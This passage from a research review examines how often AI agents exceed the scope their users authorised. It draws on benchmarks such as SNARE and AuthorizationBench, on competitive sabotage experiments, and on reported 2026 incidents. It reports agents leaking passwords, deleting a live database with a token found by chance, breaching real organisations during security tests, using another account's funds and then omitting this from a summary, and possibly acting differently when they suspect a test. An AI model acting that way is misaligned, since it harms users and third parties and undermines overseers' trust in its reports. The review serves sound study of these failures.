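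Over-reading rates for ten models ranged from 6.77% for a small Llama model to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better or worse. The researchers also tested five of the models with an added instruction to avoid unnecessary sensitive data. Over-reading fell in all five, but by less than half. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, fell from 48.22% to 36.47%.

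In PrivacyPeek, unlike in AuthorizationBench, models that completed more tasks also overstepped more (a rank correlation of 0.82). The two results may be compatible, because completion rates in PrivacyPeek ranged from 54% to 86%, and an agent that does less will also read less. Most configurations in AuthorizationBench completed about the same share of their tasks.

The minimum that Zhang, Han and colleagues use is stricter than many users would want, because it excludes information useful only for confirming an answer. If the mailbox owner's agent found the plumber's invoice and then opened his earlier quote to check the amount, the quote would fall outside the minimum, though she might be glad the agent had checked. The rates are therefore good evidence that agents read more than they need, but weaker evidence of how often users would object.

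### Provoking coding agents

In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke coding agents into overstepping. They call an agent overeager if it responds to a harmless request by taking an unauthorised action that changes files or reads a file marked as sensitive. The definition comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), an earlier benchmark that gave every agent the same prompts.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to move an old database to a new format and reuse the existing configuration. One configuration file contains the password for the live database. A careful agent would refer to the password by its variable name, but all four agents in the example copied the password itself into a new script, where anyone who received the script could read it.

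The researchers combined four frameworks with five models and ran each of the 20 pairs 500 times. Agents were overeager in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs:

| Model | OpenHands | Codex CLI | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 57.2% | 23.0% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 11.2% | 19.6% | 11.0% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 33.0% | 14.0% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.2% | 25.8% | 16.8% | 18.4% |
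| GPT-5.3-Codex | 22.6% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Average for the framework | 36.2% | 16.1% | 14.6% | 11.2% |

Qu and colleagues used logistic regression to attribute 56.1% of the variation among these pairs to the framework, 20.8% to the model and 23.1% to the interaction between them. An interaction means that a model's effect depends on the framework. GLM-5, for example, was overeager in 8% of runs in Claude Code but 57.2% in OpenHands. These shares describe differences between the 20 rates in the table and don't explain why a given agent oversteps on one task but not another.

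The framework mattered much less in AuthorizationBench, where the three frameworks averaged between 18.1% and 19.7% and OpenHands had the lowest average. The studies used different tasks and software versions, but SNARE's scoring probably also contributes to the difference in their results. It counts a run as overeager if the agent triggers a trap written for that scenario, or if it adds or deletes any file without being asked, even if it only adds a harmless file of notes. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this includes changes the user would have accepted.

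The file rule seems to account for most of the 19.51%. In the logs the researchers plotted, the traps alone caught between 1.6% and 6.5% of runs, averaged over blocks of ten rounds. The high rates for OpenHands may therefore come more from creating extra files than from misusing passwords or deleting data.

### Permission and refusal in SNARE

The scenarios in SNARE vary in whether the user has allowed the action, forbidden it or not mentioned it. Permission or prohibition can be explicit or implied, and can appear in the request itself or in project documents and code comments. This makes the benchmark unusually relevant to implied consent, but Qu and colleagues don't report an overall rate for each of these cases.

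They do list the form of consent for 26 scenarios that triggered overeager behaviour in at least 80% of the agent and model pairs that tried them:

| Form of consent | Scenarios among the 26 |
|---|---|
| Explicitly forbidden | 7 |
| Explicitly allowed | 6 |
| Forbidden by implication | 5 |
| Allowed by implication | 5 |
| Silent | 3 |

An explicit refusal doesn't always prevent the behaviour. In one scenario that withheld permission, agents in all 19 pairs that tried it were scored as overeager while fixing a failing test. But the counts don't establish whether refusals help, because the researchers selected these scenarios for their high trigger rates and don't say how many of each form they started with.

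The six scenarios with explicit permission are puzzling, since an action the user allowed shouldn't count as going beyond her wishes. An agent might have done something else she hadn't allowed, or the file rule might have counted a harmless change. The list is therefore weak evidence about how agents interpret consent.

### Why 19.51% is not a base rate

Qu and colleagues designed SNARE to find overeager behaviour efficiently, as a doctor might look for a disease in the patients most likely to have it. They divided the scenarios into 120 groups, one for each combination of 24 kinds of overstepping and five forms of consent. For each group c, the software keeps an estimate of the trigger rate θ in the form of a probability distribution:

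θ_c ~ Beta(α_c, β_c), starting from α_c = β_c = 1.

When a run in that group springs a trap, α goes up by one; otherwise, β does. Before each round, the software draws a random value from every group's distribution and favours the groups with the highest values, a method called Thompson sampling. If four of the first five runs in a group spring a trap, its estimated rate is 5/7, or 71%. A group with none in five has an estimated rate of 1/7, or 14%, so the software will usually choose the first group.

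Minimum quotas for each kind of overstepping take up 360 of the 500 runs, which leaves 140 for the software to direct freely. Trigger rates didn't rise in later rounds, so the software's choices may have had only a modest effect.

The researchers also added pressure to every scenario, such as a claim that a demonstration starts in five minutes, a tempting file in the folder, or the sentence "Feel free to clean up anything else". Many people would read that sentence as permission to clean up, but adding it doesn't change the scoring rules. An agent that acts on it could therefore count as overeager.

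For these reasons, Qu and colleagues call their figures elicitation rates, meaning how often their method can produce the behaviour. They say that ordinary tasks would produce it less often. The 19.51% figure is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% by coincidence.

Task design can push the rate much higher. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave agents security tests with written limits and a goal they could reach only by breaking those limits. Agents crossed the limits in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. The researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for situations where an agent can reach its goal within the limits.

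### Who decides what is out of scope

Each of these rates depends on a judgement about what the user authorised. AuthorizationBench takes its out-of-scope actions from the original cases. One language model wrote each contract and another checked it against the source. Two people reviewed a sample of 35 tasks and agreed on whether to keep or fix 33 of them. A third model judged the runs, and a human annotator who checked 100 of them agreed with its decision about scope in 97.

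One of the three disagreements concerned a performer who asked an AI agent to send her show dates to a booking agent. The contract listed sending the full export of her records, which included guest lists and venue access codes, as out of scope. The AI agent sent the dates with the venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. The annotator thought this went beyond the request, but the model classified the additions as useful context that didn't match the listed action. Many people would agree with that classification, since a list of dates without venues isn't much use to a booking agent.

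The judge looks only for listed actions, so AuthorizationBench can also miss unanticipated overstepping. If a contract forbids only deleting messages, for example, the judge won't flag an agent that reads the user's medical letters while tidying her inbox. The 19.2% therefore tends to be too low as a measure of all overstepping on these tasks, though the choice of tasks makes it too high for everyday use.

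People disagree more when they have to judge every action. In Caldwell and colleagues' study, five annotators marked each action that they thought broke the written limits. In 68 of 100 runs, all five agreed on whether the agent had stayed in scope. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64. An AI judge flagged nine runs that most annotators considered in scope, but one or two annotators had also flagged eight of those nine. The disagreement seems to come from the limits themselves as much as from the judge's mistakes.

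Annotators agreed more (kappa 0.84) in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), where they judged whether each step by a computer-using agent fitted the user's task. They disagreed mainly about how serious the harm was. Some of the steps involved obeying malicious instructions, which is probably easier to recognise than stretching a vague limit.

Knowing how a run turned out can also sway annotators. If an agent finds an invoice in the medical folder, a reviewer may decide that the folder was in scope. *MobileGrail* (2026), which studies agents on phones, therefore has annotators write down what the user authorised before they see what the agent did. Zhang, Han and colleagues likewise fixed the minimum information needed for each task in advance.

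This prevents hindsight from changing the labels, but the labels are still other people's predictions of what a user would want, and users may disagree. The people Wu and colleagues surveyed, for example, often willingly shared data that the researchers considered unnecessary. A benchmark based on the researchers' list would count an agent as overstepping if it collected that data.

Zhang, Han and colleagues suggest that in real use, the person responsible for a workflow should set its scope with help from a privacy reviewer or another expert. A company could do that for its payroll, but the owner of a mailbox would have to set the scope alone for each new request. Each time, she would face the same problem of listing everything private as when she connected the mailbox.

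### What short simulations leave out

Each run in AuthorizationBench is limited to about five minutes and 35 steps. A real agent may work through the night, or return to a mailbox every day for a year under the same standing permission. It then has many more chances to overstep, and more time to forget a limit the user mentioned at the start.

Simulated workplaces also lack the informal understandings that people develop. Members of a small team may be used to tidying each other's files, so nobody would mind an action that looks out of scope. In another team, everyone may know to leave a certain folder alone even though it has no lock or label. The simulated user has fixed wishes and answers consistently, whereas a real user may change her mind or be persuaded by how an agent phrases its question.

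Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Caldwell and colleagues point out that an agent might become more careful, or might treat the exercise as a game and cross limits it would respect with a real client. They don't know which effect is stronger.

AuthorizationBench and SNARE also don't compare broad and narrow access on the same task. An agent that read a private finance file might have taken its access as permission, or it might have been searching for a number without considering permission. The rates of overstepping would look the same in either case.

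## What agents treat as permission

Researchers can test what an agent treats as permission by keeping its access fixed and changing something else, such as the wording of the request or the list of actions the agent sees. If its behaviour then changes, access alone can't explain what it does.

### Removing the paragraph about consent

The group that later built SNARE ran an experiment of this kind on coding agents in *Overeager Coding Agents*. Their software, OverEager-Gen, produces test scenarios. OverEager-Bench is a set of 500 of them, which the researchers ran about 7,500 times in total with four frameworks and six models. SNARE later borrowed their definition of overeager behaviour, which in symbols covers any action op for which

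op ∉ A and (Δwrite ≠ ∅ or Δread ∩ R ≠ ∅).

A is the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or by implication, so it corresponds to the delegated scope D. Δwrite is what the action changes, and Δread is what it reads. R is a list of sensitive places that the researchers fix beforehand, such as login keys and command history. An unauthorised read counts only if it touches something on that list, so opening a medical folder without authorisation would not count unless the folder was listed.

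In one run, a user asked Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, to deploy a service to staging, where programmers test software before releasing it. The agent searched the command history for a database password, and nothing blocked the search. It copied the password it found into a new file and deployed the service as requested.

To test the effect of stated limits, the researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions. Both had the same files, tools and scoring rules, but one prompt included a paragraph headed "Scope of consent" and the other did not. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models:

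| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the paragraph | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% | 17.1 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% | 17.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% | 11.9 points |

With GLM-4.6, the agent overstepped in 13 scenarios without the paragraph and in none with it. If the paragraph made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 4,000 tries. The differences for the other two models were also statistically significant. The agents had the same access in both versions, so the words in the prompt must have changed their behaviour.

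### Matching limits or learning from them

The researchers conclude that when a prompt spells out the limits, the agent "stops inferring boundaries and starts pattern-matching declaration text". On this reading, a benchmark that states the scope measures how well an agent follows stated limits, and provides little evidence of how it would judge a request that comes without them.

A simpler explanation is that the paragraph gives the agent information it didn't have. A new employee tidying a shared folder will also throw away fewer of the wrong files if a note lists which ones to keep, and this wouldn't suggest that she had stopped thinking. A clear statement of scope is strong evidence of what the user wants, so an agent should behave differently after reading it.

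The scoring makes the two explanations harder to separate. Without the paragraph, the user no longer states the limit, but the scoring rules still include it, so an agent can break a rule that only the researchers know. In the main example in *Overeager Coding Agents*, a user asks for a clean-up of a folder with two junk files, two project files and an old settings file that holds the only copy of some live passwords. Three of the four frameworks deleted the settings file, which is a serious mistake, but a request to clean up gives an agent some reason to delete things that look old.

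The agents also stayed within the limits in about four out of five runs without the paragraph. Some of those scenarios may have given them no reason to exceed the limits, but in others they probably inferred the limit from the request or the file names. This is some evidence that agents can do more than match text.

A better test would give agents a paragraph that states some limits but omits an equally obvious one. An agent that only matches text would respect the stated limits and break the unstated one as often as it would without the paragraph. An agent that learns from the paragraph might become more careful about both. Or it might assume the list is complete, as a sensible person sometimes would. If a mailbox owner tells her agent to stay out of the tax folder, the agent may infer that the medical folder is permitted.

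The effect of stating limits was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, which varied in five features at once, including prompt style, the number of distracting files and how clearly the text stated the limits. With Claude Code and GLM-4.6, the overeager rate was 14.4% when the text didn't mention scope, 12.2% when a project document hinted at it, and 11.8% when the text explicitly put things out of scope. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 13.2%, 12.2% and 10.1%. Neither trend was statistically significant.

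The researchers treat the larger effect, which they found in scenarios especially sensitive to wording, as an upper bound. The effect may also be partly due to chance. When they repeated the smaller test with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the paragraph fell from 21.1% to 6.6%.

Neither explanation fits these results well, because an agent shouldn't break explicit limits in a tenth of its runs whether it mechanically matches them or understands them. In one run with an explicit statement of scope, an agent deleted a folder that held a database file needed for legal compliance and a note marked "do not delete", describing them as temporary leftovers. A mailbox owner who types "stay out of the medical folder" makes her wishes clear and probably reduces the risk somewhat, but she can't rely on the instruction to keep the agent out.

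### Why OpenHands ranks both lowest and highest

Changing the framework while keeping the model had a larger effect in *Overeager Coding Agents* than changing the model within a framework. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Across the three models that all the frameworks shared, rates ranged from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands and from 5.4% to 27.7% in the other three. Yet OpenHands had by far the highest rates in SNARE, the later benchmark by Qu and colleagues. Averaging over the same three model families gives:

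| Framework | OverEager-Bench | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Codex CLI | 8.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 11.2% | 10.9% |
| OpenHands | 1.9% | 44.3% |

The earlier paper explains OpenHands' low rates by saying that it asks the user before continuing, while the other frameworks are more permissive. This would suggest that a developer can prevent most overstepping by having the agent check with its user. But the researchers had switched off interactive confirmation in the frameworks, including OpenHands, so that the tests could run unattended. An agent might still have stopped to ask a question in ordinary text. If OpenHands had done so often, though, it should have finished fewer tasks, and it finished the most, at 74.8%.

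OpenHands' restraint also varied with the task. In a repeat of the benchmark that broke results down by type of overstepping, it deleted too much in 20.0% of the relevant clean-up runs, compared with 8.0% for Claude Code. A framework that reliably asked before continuing should have done well on those tasks.

The different scoring most likely explains the reversal. OverEager-Bench counts a run only if the agent triggers a trap written for the scenario. It lacks SNARE's rule about added and deleted files, which Qu and colleagues cite when comparing their OpenHands rates with the earlier ones. If OpenHands often leaves extra files behind, it would look restrained in OverEager-Bench and reckless in SNARE even if it behaved similarly in both.

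SNARE's added pressure, selective sampling and different versions of two models may also have contributed. But SNARE applied the pressure to every framework, and the averages for Claude Code and Gemini CLI hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in both benchmarks, and its rate in OpenHands still rose from 1.1% to 42.8%. Scoring the SNARE logs again without the file rule would show how much of the rise the rule accounts for.

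The software around a model can clearly affect what the model does, though it made little difference in AuthorizationBench. These studies don't yet show that any one framework is better than the rest at identifying users' limits.

### When a permitted action appears on the menu

Kanchi studied two agents with the same permissions but separate assignments. Each agent receives a written record of the one software release it must prepare before a deadline. Both need machines from the same limited pool, and both have a role that lets them cancel or restart any release in the project. If one agent cancels a job in the other's release, it goes outside its assignment and reduces the other's score from 100 to 0. Kanchi calls going outside the assignment a crossing.

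The reward for an agent with score S, when the other agent has score S′, is

R = (1 − λ)S + λ(50 + (S − S′)/2).

With λ = 0, the agent earns its own score, whatever the other agent scores. With λ = 1, only the difference between their scores counts. In that case, an agent that scores 0 while the other scores 100 earns nothing, but if it wrecks the other agent's release so that both score 0, it earns 50.

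Kanchi varied three things independently: whether the reward was competitive, whether the prompt listed the action against the other agent's release among the possible moves, and whether it stated what that action would achieve. Three models each completed about 52 runs in each of the eight combinations. The tool for interfering was available in all of them. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent crossed:

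| Reward | Action against the other release | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with its payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Each "not listed" row covers two combinations, with and without payoff information, and no agent crossed in either. When there was competition and the prompt listed the action, stating the payoff significantly increased crossings for all three models. Competition without a stated payoff had a clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

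Every agent could have interfered at any time, but none did until the action was listed as an option. This is the best evidence here that agents don't simply treat access as permission. Some of the results are weaker because GLM-5 returned no text in about 30% of its calls in two of the unlisted combinations. The pattern was also slightly less consistent in an earlier test, where agents handled security incidents and each model had ten runs per condition. Kanchi writes that no model crossed in that test without a listing, but the reported counts include one crossing by GLM-5. Listing the action and its effect raised GLM-5's count to nine out of ten.

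Listing an option could matter for two reasons. The agent may not have thought of interfering until it saw the option, or it may have assumed that whoever wrote the menu approved of everything on it. People often make that second inference, and it's reasonable, since a restaurant doesn't usually print dishes it refuses to serve. Kanchi's experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but a variation could do so by adding a label saying that software had automatically listed everything the account could do. An agent that had read the menu as approval should then interfere less often, while one that had merely noticed the option should interfere as often as before.

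The agents' written reasoning further supports the idea that they were pursuing the reward. In the release experiment, the agent's reasoning mentioned the reward formula or the agents' relative standing in 88% of crossings, and in about half the agent worked through the arithmetic. Kanchi acknowledges that written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced a decision. But these agents seem to have considered the reward for interfering more often than whether anyone had allowed it.

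The agents' competitive reward didn't override the limits their principal had put in writing. Agency law gives a human agent authority to do what the principal's objectives reasonably require, which could seem to include some freedom to obstruct a rival when the objective rewards beating it. But that authority depends on everything the principal has said, including the written limits. Similarly, a sales manager who offers a bonus to whoever sells most doesn't authorise anyone to delete a colleague's customer list.

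The pressure was also unusually strong. A simulation showed that an agent playing perfectly could finish its own release in time, but the agent that started behind never did in 1,247 runs. In practice, it could improve its position only by interfering. Few people would put a mail agent in that situation, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The effect of presentation probably does carry over, since many frameworks show the model a list of everything it can reach. If reading works the same way, an agent whose screen shows "Medical (14 messages)" beside "House" may be more likely to open the medical folder than one that has to go looking for it.

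The person who controls the menu can therefore influence what an agent does without changing any permission. Kanchi warns that an insider could exploit this, since the logs would show an ordinary permitted action by the agent. A developer could cause the same behaviour by accident, by providing a list meant to save the agent a search.

### Holding back because of harm

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't cross in any of their 100 combined runs. The comparison with older models rests on fewer runs, because the 100 are split between two models and several conditions, including 20 runs in which the prompt didn't list the action. In the security-test condition where other models crossed most often, neither newer model crossed in any of its ten runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in nine of ten. A model that crosses 26% of the time would still have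 about a one in twenty chance of completing ten runs without crossing.

The newer models often noticed the opportunity for sabotage. Claude Sonnet 5.5 called it a tempting shortcut but declined because "that would harm the other participant and isn't right". Kanchi classified the explanations for declining by keyword and found that about 88% involved harm or fairness, about 28% involved ownership or scope, and some involved both.

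When an action is both harmful and outside the assignment, either reason is enough to stop it, so the experiment can't show what these models would do if only one applied. The distinction matters for other actions:

| Action | An agent that avoids only harm | An agent that respects only its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling another agent's release | Refuses | Refuses |
| Reading private letters that the task doesn't need | May go ahead, because nothing seems to be damaged | Refuses |
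| Exaggerating the urgency of its own incident to get ahead | Refuses, if it foresees the effect | May go ahead |

Reading is the most troubling case for an agent that asks only whether its action will hurt somebody. Reading a letter doesn't change it, and the agent may not plan to show it to anyone, so it can easily decide that a quick look is fine. But the owner may object that she never agreed to the look, whatever came of it.

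An agent with a good understanding of harm might recognise that people mind others reading their medical letters, and count that as a harm in itself. It would probably leave a medical folder alone. It would have more trouble with a folder called "Misc", where the owner keeps her letters to her sister, because the name doesn't suggest a risk.

The stated reasons could also be misleading. A model may not mention its assignment because the limit is obvious, or may talk about harm because its training rewarded that kind of explanation. The keyword method is also crude, and Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes showed signs of suspecting a test. GPT-6 Astra never crossed the limit in the security test either, but it returned no text in more than nine out of ten calls, so it is unclear whether it was exercising restraint, or why.

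AuthorizationBench gives a different reason to doubt that avoiding harm is enough. Zhang and colleagues report that, on matched tasks, only one of the four models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, overstepped significantly less often when doing so would cause direct harm (17.9%, against 24.4% when it wouldn't). Those tasks involved different models and much weaker temptations. A more direct test would give Claude Sonnet 5.5 access to a folder outside its assignment and an easy reason to look inside, in a case where looking would do no visible harm.

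### Enforcing the assignment

An organisation can block actions outside an agent's assignment rather than depend on the agent's reasons. Kanchi tried this in a revised version of the security test, where two agents each handle one incident and take turns using a shared slot for urgent cases. Both have more than enough time to meet their deadlines. Their shared role lets either agent delay the other by lowering the priority of the other agent's incident, but their assignments don't allow this.

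One safeguard was a simple program that refused any action on an incident not assigned to the agent. The other was a smaller language model that saw each proposed action and the list of assignments before deciding whether to allow it. Each combination had 40 runs:

| Model | Runs with a crossing, no safeguard | Missed deadlines, no safeguard | Missed deadlines, program | Missed deadlines, language model |
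|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Missed deadlines are those of the agent whose incident the other might have delayed. Both safeguards stopped every crossing. The program was certain to, since it refuses exactly what Kanchi counts as a crossing. Its effect on deadlines is more informative, because agents could have found another way to hold each other back. With the program blocking the shortcut, both agents finished their own tasks in all 40 runs for every model. Without it, both finished in only 16 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21 with DeepSeek V3.2.

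The organisation did not have to rewrite its permissions for either safeguard. The shared role still covered both incidents, and the extra check compared each action with the current assignment. This is a practical way to keep broad permissions while respecting a narrower scope if a company already records who is responsible for what, but a mailbox owner usually has no such record to provide.

An agent could still harm the other agent while staying within its assignment. It could overstate how serious its own incident was and so take the slot from the other agent. Neither safeguard stopped this, because the agent was allowed to set its own incident's priority. This happened in five runs with a safeguard in place, and in one of them the other agent missed its deadline, which is the single miss in the last column. The language model's decisions depended mostly on whose incident an action named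 and little on the action's effect. In a separate demonstration, it blocked a change that would have helped the other agent.

A mail agent could mislead its owner without opening any folder she had forbidden. If it searched carelessly and told her that the plumber had never sent an invoice, she might refuse to pay a bill she owed. Limits on what it may open would not prevent that, so she would also need a way to check what it tells her.

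Kanchi is the sole author of this work, which takes place entirely in simulations with two agents and unusually clear assignments. A software fault deleted partial records of 50 crashed runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though most of these later ran again successfully. The remaining logs are public, so other researchers can recompute the counts without running any model. The test would be harder to repeat where responsibilities overlap or change during the day, as they do in most offices, because the program could then refuse an action that everyone involved would have approved.

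## Reports from deployed systems

In Kanchi's simulations, a written record showed which work belonged to each agent. Few deployed agents have such a record. When an agent without one goes too far, people have to work out from old settings, messages and memories what its principal had entrusted to it. Five cases from 2026 left enough evidence to attempt this, and each involves a different mistake about what counts as permission.

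### A lasting approval to send messages

Muse is a personal agent that Meta released in the United States in September 2026. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that Muse let him give it one-time or lasting permission to message buyers, and that he chose "Allow Always". The messages used a template that included the pickup address he had typed in.

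When a buyer called Usman asked about a keyboard, Muse accepted his low offer, gave him Robb's home address and arranged for him to collect it that evening. According to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, Usman arrived at about 9:15, and twelve minutes later he received an automatic message from Robb's account saying "Yep I'm here!" Robb wasn't there, and he knew nothing about the sale until Muse told him, after Usman had left and given him a bad rating.

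Robb had expected the agent to check with him before it shared his address or accepted an offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Mint reports that Meta said it had found no breach of its privacy controls but would make the permission prompt clearer. These positions are compatible because the settings could allow actions that Robb had not meant to authorize.

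Robb's complaint is stronger about the offer than about the address. A seller who enters a pickup address and turns on automatic replies can expect buyers to receive the address, since they can't collect anything without it. Agreeing to a price is a separate decision, and a human assistant hired to answer buyers' questions wouldn't normally assume he could also close the sale. Robb did choose a lasting permission over a one-time one, but that mostly shows he didn't want to approve every message.

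Robb then told Muse to stop sending out his address and asked some friends to test it. IT之家's *Meta AI 智能体 Muse 被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易*, which draws on reporting by the Guardian, says that Muse still disclosed the address, to five people in all. Any disclosure after he told it to stop was clearly out of scope. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

### One file, several passwords

A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to a program. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file, which also held passwords for live systems and a token for the company's human resources software. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that the assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked on a fresh copy of the project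 that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables and exposed more passwords.

The assistant had permission to open the file but needed only one line. Ordinary commands can extract a single line without showing a model the rest, so reading the whole file was convenient but unnecessary. Whoever stored the passwords together also gave anyone who could open the file access to all of them, probably without thinking of it as granting access. Retrieving the environment variables is harder to defend, because the instructions named a file, and when it was missing the assistant could have asked the engineer where to find the token.

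In the end the assistant admitted that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them. TechRadar does not report what the company did next. The account comes from NordLayer, a security company that observed the session through its own monitoring product and doesn't name the customer. But Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved similarly in AuthorizationBench, where it also listed environment variables when it couldn't find what it needed.

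NordLayer describes another case, where the principal is harder to identify. An employee couldn't reach his company's internal documentation through the assistant's official connection, so he asked whether a new token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that the token worked. The assistant understood what the employee wanted, but it may have gone against the wishes of the company, which controlled the documentation and had apparently chosen to block the official connection.

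### A token for managing domain names

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's staging environment, it found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

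To do so, it used a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for the company's services. It could also delete volumes, and the volume the agent deleted held the live data. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Crane says the project had explicit safety rules.

Some people on social media blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The critics have a point about technical permission, since the agent could read files on a computer where a powerful token was stored. But Crane stored the token for another job and did not know it could delete a volume, so storing it there is no evidence that he wanted an agent to delete one.

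Crane and Railway disagree about whether Crane could have granted narrower access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that tokens limited to one workspace or project already existed. He concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token for the entire account. Workspace and project tokens limit where a program can act, but the only option he describes as having more detailed permissions is OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps. Even a project token might have let software that managed domains delete a volume in the same project.

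Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data. It also changed its interface so that volumes deleted by software remain recoverable for 48 hours (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The delay gives the principal time to object after an agent has exceeded its scope, though it doesn't limit what a token can do.

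### Reachable systems in a security test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses the incidents behind Kanchi's remark about models that took everything accessible to be in scope. Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In each test, the model had to find secret data on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt described the model as having no internet access but set no limits on where it could look, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). A configuration error had left the test machines online.

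An agent that believes it has no internet access can reasonably conclude that any system it reaches is part of the exercise. That conclusion was false here because the people running the test had wrongly indicated that there was no internet access. A human agent who made the same mistake might have a good excuse in a dispute with Anthropic, but not in one with the three organisations, which had never agreed to take part. Anthropic had no authority to permit access to their systems.

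The excuse also fails once the agent has reason to think a system is real. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that an internal research model stopped after concluding that the system was real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on against a company that shared the fictional target's name, and in two of its four runs it decided that the testers must have included the company on purpose. This suggests that access and a lack of stated limits don't fully determine what an agent will do. The models faced different exercises, so the results don't prove that one respects limits better than another.

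Anthropic halted its security tests and began notifying the organisations. The two it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair where a model believed it was in a simulation, but less fair where it had recognised that a system was real and continued. Mint reports that Anthropic said in August it was adding explicit boundaries to its test environments.

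### Money that seemed abandoned

During training, an internal OpenAI model related to GPT-5.6 Sol had to deploy programs on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain whose currency has no monetary value. Deploying a program costs a small fee, and the model couldn't get any currency from the services that give it away. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the model found a funded account whose key was publicly known and used it to pay the fee.

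The model had briefly considered whether this was ethical, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that the currency was worthless. It was probably right that nobody would suffer much. But as OpenAI wrote in its report on the case, a model can "substitute its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission". Kanchi's results left open the possibility of this kind of agent, which avoids causing damage but might ignore whose property or task it is dealing with.

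If developers on the network generally understood test currency left under a published key as an invitation for strangers to use it, leaving it there could signal the owner's consent. The key alone doesn't establish such a convention, since the owner may have used a public key by mistake.

The model's final summary left out where the money had come from. The incident happened on June 26, but OpenAI didn't discover it until September 25, so nobody could object for three months. OpenAI says it will introduce safeguards that prevent live internet access in such cases.

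### What developers report from their own tests

OpenAI has disclosed another case that didn't involve a security exercise. According to Mint, an internal model researching public statistics had trouble finding what it was looking for and entered non-public parts of an Australian government service. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or credentials, and it introduced stronger isolation and more monitoring.

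Most of these agents overstepped after the permitted route had failed because the configuration file was missing, the credentials didn't match, the free currency was unavailable or the fictional target was out of reach. Muse is the exception, since nothing had gone wrong when it accepted the offer. A handful of publicised cases can't show how common this pattern is, but they suggest that an agent should be most willing to ask its principal a question when the obvious way of doing the task has stopped working, because its next idea is less likely to be something the principal had in mind. For a mail agent, that would be when it has searched the ordinary mail and found no invoice.

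Anthropic's disclosure is unusual because it gives the total number of test runs reviewed. The company found that six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to unauthorised access to real organisations. This is not the rate at which Claude misuses access. Help Net Security quotes Anthropic as saying that it reviewed runs in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access, and in many of them the model may have had no reason to look for it. The count also leaves out any overstepping within the simulation. It was incomplete as well, because a review in September found a fourth incident, from January.

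### Surveys of organisations

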